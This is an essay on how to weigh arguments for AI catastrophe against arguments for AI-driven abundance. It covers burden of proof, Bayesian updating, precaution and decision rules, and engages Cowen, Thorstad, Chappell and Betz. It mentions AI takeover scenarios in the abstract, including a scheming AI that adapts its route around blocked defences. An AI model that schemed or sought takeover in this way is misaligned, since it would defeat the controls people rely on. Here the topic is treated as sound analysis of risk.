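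A single probability can also hide how little evidence supports it. *Possibilistic forecast verification* (2026) compares a statistician who has flipped a coin 100 times with a pundit predicting a match between two obscure teams. Both may say 50:50, but one more piece of evidence should change the pundit's estimate much more. An estimate of 20 per cent for either AI outcome is more like the pundit's. It is reasonable to hold such an estimate and expect to change it soon.

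Cowen also applies his agnosticism unevenly. He rejects detailed arguments for catastrophe because, he says, no one can foresee the effects of a radical technology, yet he expects AI's benefits to considerably outweigh its harms. He could defend this by pointing to printing and fire, which did more good than harm. But he would then be forecasting from a base rate, so Alexander's question about which comparison to use would apply. This criticism does not affect Cowen's claim that standing still is not an option, because that claim is about what people can choose rather than what will happen.

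### The case for one standard

People who predict takeover and people who predict abundance often start from the same premise, that AI will soon be better than experts at most mental work. In AI 2027, the same systems cure cancer and later kill almost everyone. Both outcomes also depend on some of the same steps. Someone who thinks AI can't rush a clinical trial, because human bodies take time to respond, should also doubt that it could perfect an untested biological weapon in a few weeks. And if AI could get around slow regulators to cure diseases, it might get around other controls too.

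Uneven standards also let readers reach the conclusion they want. Suppose a reader thinks a claim is 20 per cent likely, then reads three arguments that should each double the odds and three that should each halve them. A reader who applies the same standard to all six stays at 20 per cent. A reader who rejects only the unwelcome arguments, each for a real flaw, ends at 67 per cent if they want the claim to be true and at 3 per cent if they want it to be false.

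Holding both sides to one standard means asking, for each claim, how likely authors would be to find a good mechanism if the claim were true, and how likely if it were false. The answers can differ, so the standard does not require the same amount of detail from everyone. If Cowen is right that destruction is easy to describe, authors might produce a convincing disaster story 80 per cent of the time when disaster is coming and 60 per cent of the time when it isn't. Such a story would raise the probability of disaster only from 20 to 25 per cent. If hopeful stories are harder to complete, the corresponding figures might be 40 and 10 per cent, and a convincing story would raise the probability of a good outcome from 20 to 50 per cent. MIRI thinks hopeful stories are easy to invent too. If so, a convincing one should raise the probability by less.

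### Reasons for treating the sides differently

Some people settle the matter by assigning a burden of proof. In Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), Thorstad places it on anyone who makes a strong claim about the long-term future. One claim he criticizes is the "time of perils" hypothesis, that existential risk is high now but will soon fall enormously and stay low for a very long time. He argues that such claims start with tiny probabilities because so many of them are mutually exclusive, and at most 100 mutually exclusive claims can have a 1 per cent chance each. He gives the example of a rival future in which everyone must listen to endless Christmas carols, and says he would readily give it a chance below 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

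The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replies in the comments that people disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with. He thinks nobody should treat their own starting point as the justified one and demand that others argue them out of it. Another commenter, David Mathers, thinks the carols are a poor comparison, because existential risk could fall in many different ways and people have a lasting reason to want it to. He is using the conjunction rule to support a vaguer claim.

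Thorstad is right that a strong claim needs support, but this applies to optimists as well as pessimists. Predictions of an AI takeover and of a century of medical progress in ten years are both strong claims. So is the claim that AI will stay easy to control, if someone relies on it to oppose a safety rule. Anyone who wants another person to believe or do something has the burden of proof, and that includes both sides.

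Another proposed difference is that a disaster needs only one pathway to succeed, while a good future needs many things to go right. This is true of only some outcomes. A world in which everyone is secure and prosperous requires working institutions, peace and a way to share income, and one engineered plague could ruin it. But one successful drug is enough to cure a disease, even if others fail, and a takeover requires every important defence to fail. Whether one pathway is enough depends on how the outcome is defined, so a fair comparison would use equally broad outcomes, such as "AI does something terrible" and "AI does something wonderful", or a lasting takeover and lasting abundance.

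A better reason for the loss to differ between the two sides is that an adversary can adapt. If three routes to a disaster would work 30, 25 and 20 per cent of the time, an accident that is equally likely to follow any of them has an average chance of 25 per cent. Blocking the most dangerous route lowers that to 15 per cent, a cut of two-fifths. An intelligent attacker would choose the 30 per cent route and switch to the 25 per cent route if the first were blocked, so the same block would cut its chance of success by only one-sixth. Refuting one story about a scheming AI should therefore reassure people less than refuting one story about an accident.

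An author therefore doesn't have to predict the attacker's exact route, but still has to show that the attacker has several workable routes and would want to use them. The presence of an adaptive opponent also doesn't neatly separate bad outcomes from good ones. Optimists face such opponents too, since tumours evolve resistance to drugs and firms that lose money from a reform look for ways around it. Some gradual losses of control involve no adversary at all.

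Authors may leave a mechanism out of a public argument because publishing it would be dangerous, but that reason is weaker if they also decline to share it privately. Thorstad told Pierson and Gibert that when he pressed effective altruists for a detailed argument about how a pandemic could end humanity, they said they couldn't give one because the information was hazardous. He asked a senior figure why they didn't tell the CIA, and got no response. This is his account of private conversations, but the question was a good one. Optimists can similarly cite commercial secrecy, but a drug company that refused to show its data even to a regulator would deserve the same suspicion.

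### Belief and action

Precaution is a reason to act on a danger before anyone has proved it, but not a reason to think the danger more likely. Suppose a safety measure costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 100. Judged by expected value (here, the loss multiplied by its probability), the measure is worth taking whenever the chance of the loss is above 1 per cent. If a critic exposes a missing mechanism and rightly lowers the estimate from 20 to 11 per cent, the measure is still worth taking. If the measure cost 15 units, the same criticism would reverse the decision.

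Chappell uses this reasoning on a much larger scale. He argues that even a 1 per cent chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the stakes high in expectation, so showing that a hypothesis is probably false isn't enough to dismiss it. His arithmetic is right, but Thorstad replies on Reflective Altruism that repeating the move quickly makes an argument very unlikely to hold. If an argument relies on three claims, each with a 1 per cent chance given the ones before it, it has a one-in-a-million chance of holding. Very large stakes can make up for one or two such reductions in probability, but not a dozen.

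Some decision rules avoid probabilities. Betz (2016), in *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, describes one that gives the best case a weight β between 0 and 1 and the worst case the remaining weight:

β × (value of best case) + (1 − β) × (value of worst case)

Suppose, with invented values, that the outcome of fast AI development could range from −1,000 to +100, and that of slow development from −200 to +60. Fast development scores higher only if β is above 0.95, so only an extreme optimist would choose it. The rule applies the same formula to hopes and fears, and it requires only one possible story at each extreme. This is also a weakness, because anyone can change the answer by imagining a worse disaster or a greater success.

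The philosopher Stephen Gardiner argues that people should take precautions against the worst case only when they have no reliable probabilities, they care little about what they could gain beyond the safe option, and the other options could have unacceptable outcomes. The worst case must also be realistic. AI probably meets the conditions about probabilities and unacceptable outcomes. It may fail the one about gains, because someone with an incurable illness cares a great deal about what they might gain from AI.

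Irreversibility strengthens the case for precaution because extinction is permanent, whereas a delayed technology can still arrive later, though too late for anyone who dies in the meantime. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year. If AI were certain to cure it, and we counted only people alive today, a year's delay would be justified if it lowered the risk of AI killing all 8 billion of them by at least 0.125 percentage points. If the chance of a cure were 20 per cent, 0.025 points would be enough. Counting future generations would lower both thresholds much further.

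Those thresholds are small, but a supporter of delay still has to argue that the delay would lower the risk at all. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson suggests a symmetry test: if someone rejects an option because it might lead to disaster, ask whether the alternative might lead to one as bad. Cowen fears that a pause would let China take the lead, and Davidson objected to Plan A because a pause might make a later race much faster. A supporter of delay can't answer either objection with a general argument that AI could kill everyone, and has to explain what people would do with the extra year. Someone who says that the year would lead to millions of deaths likewise has to explain how the cure would have reached patients sooner without the delay.
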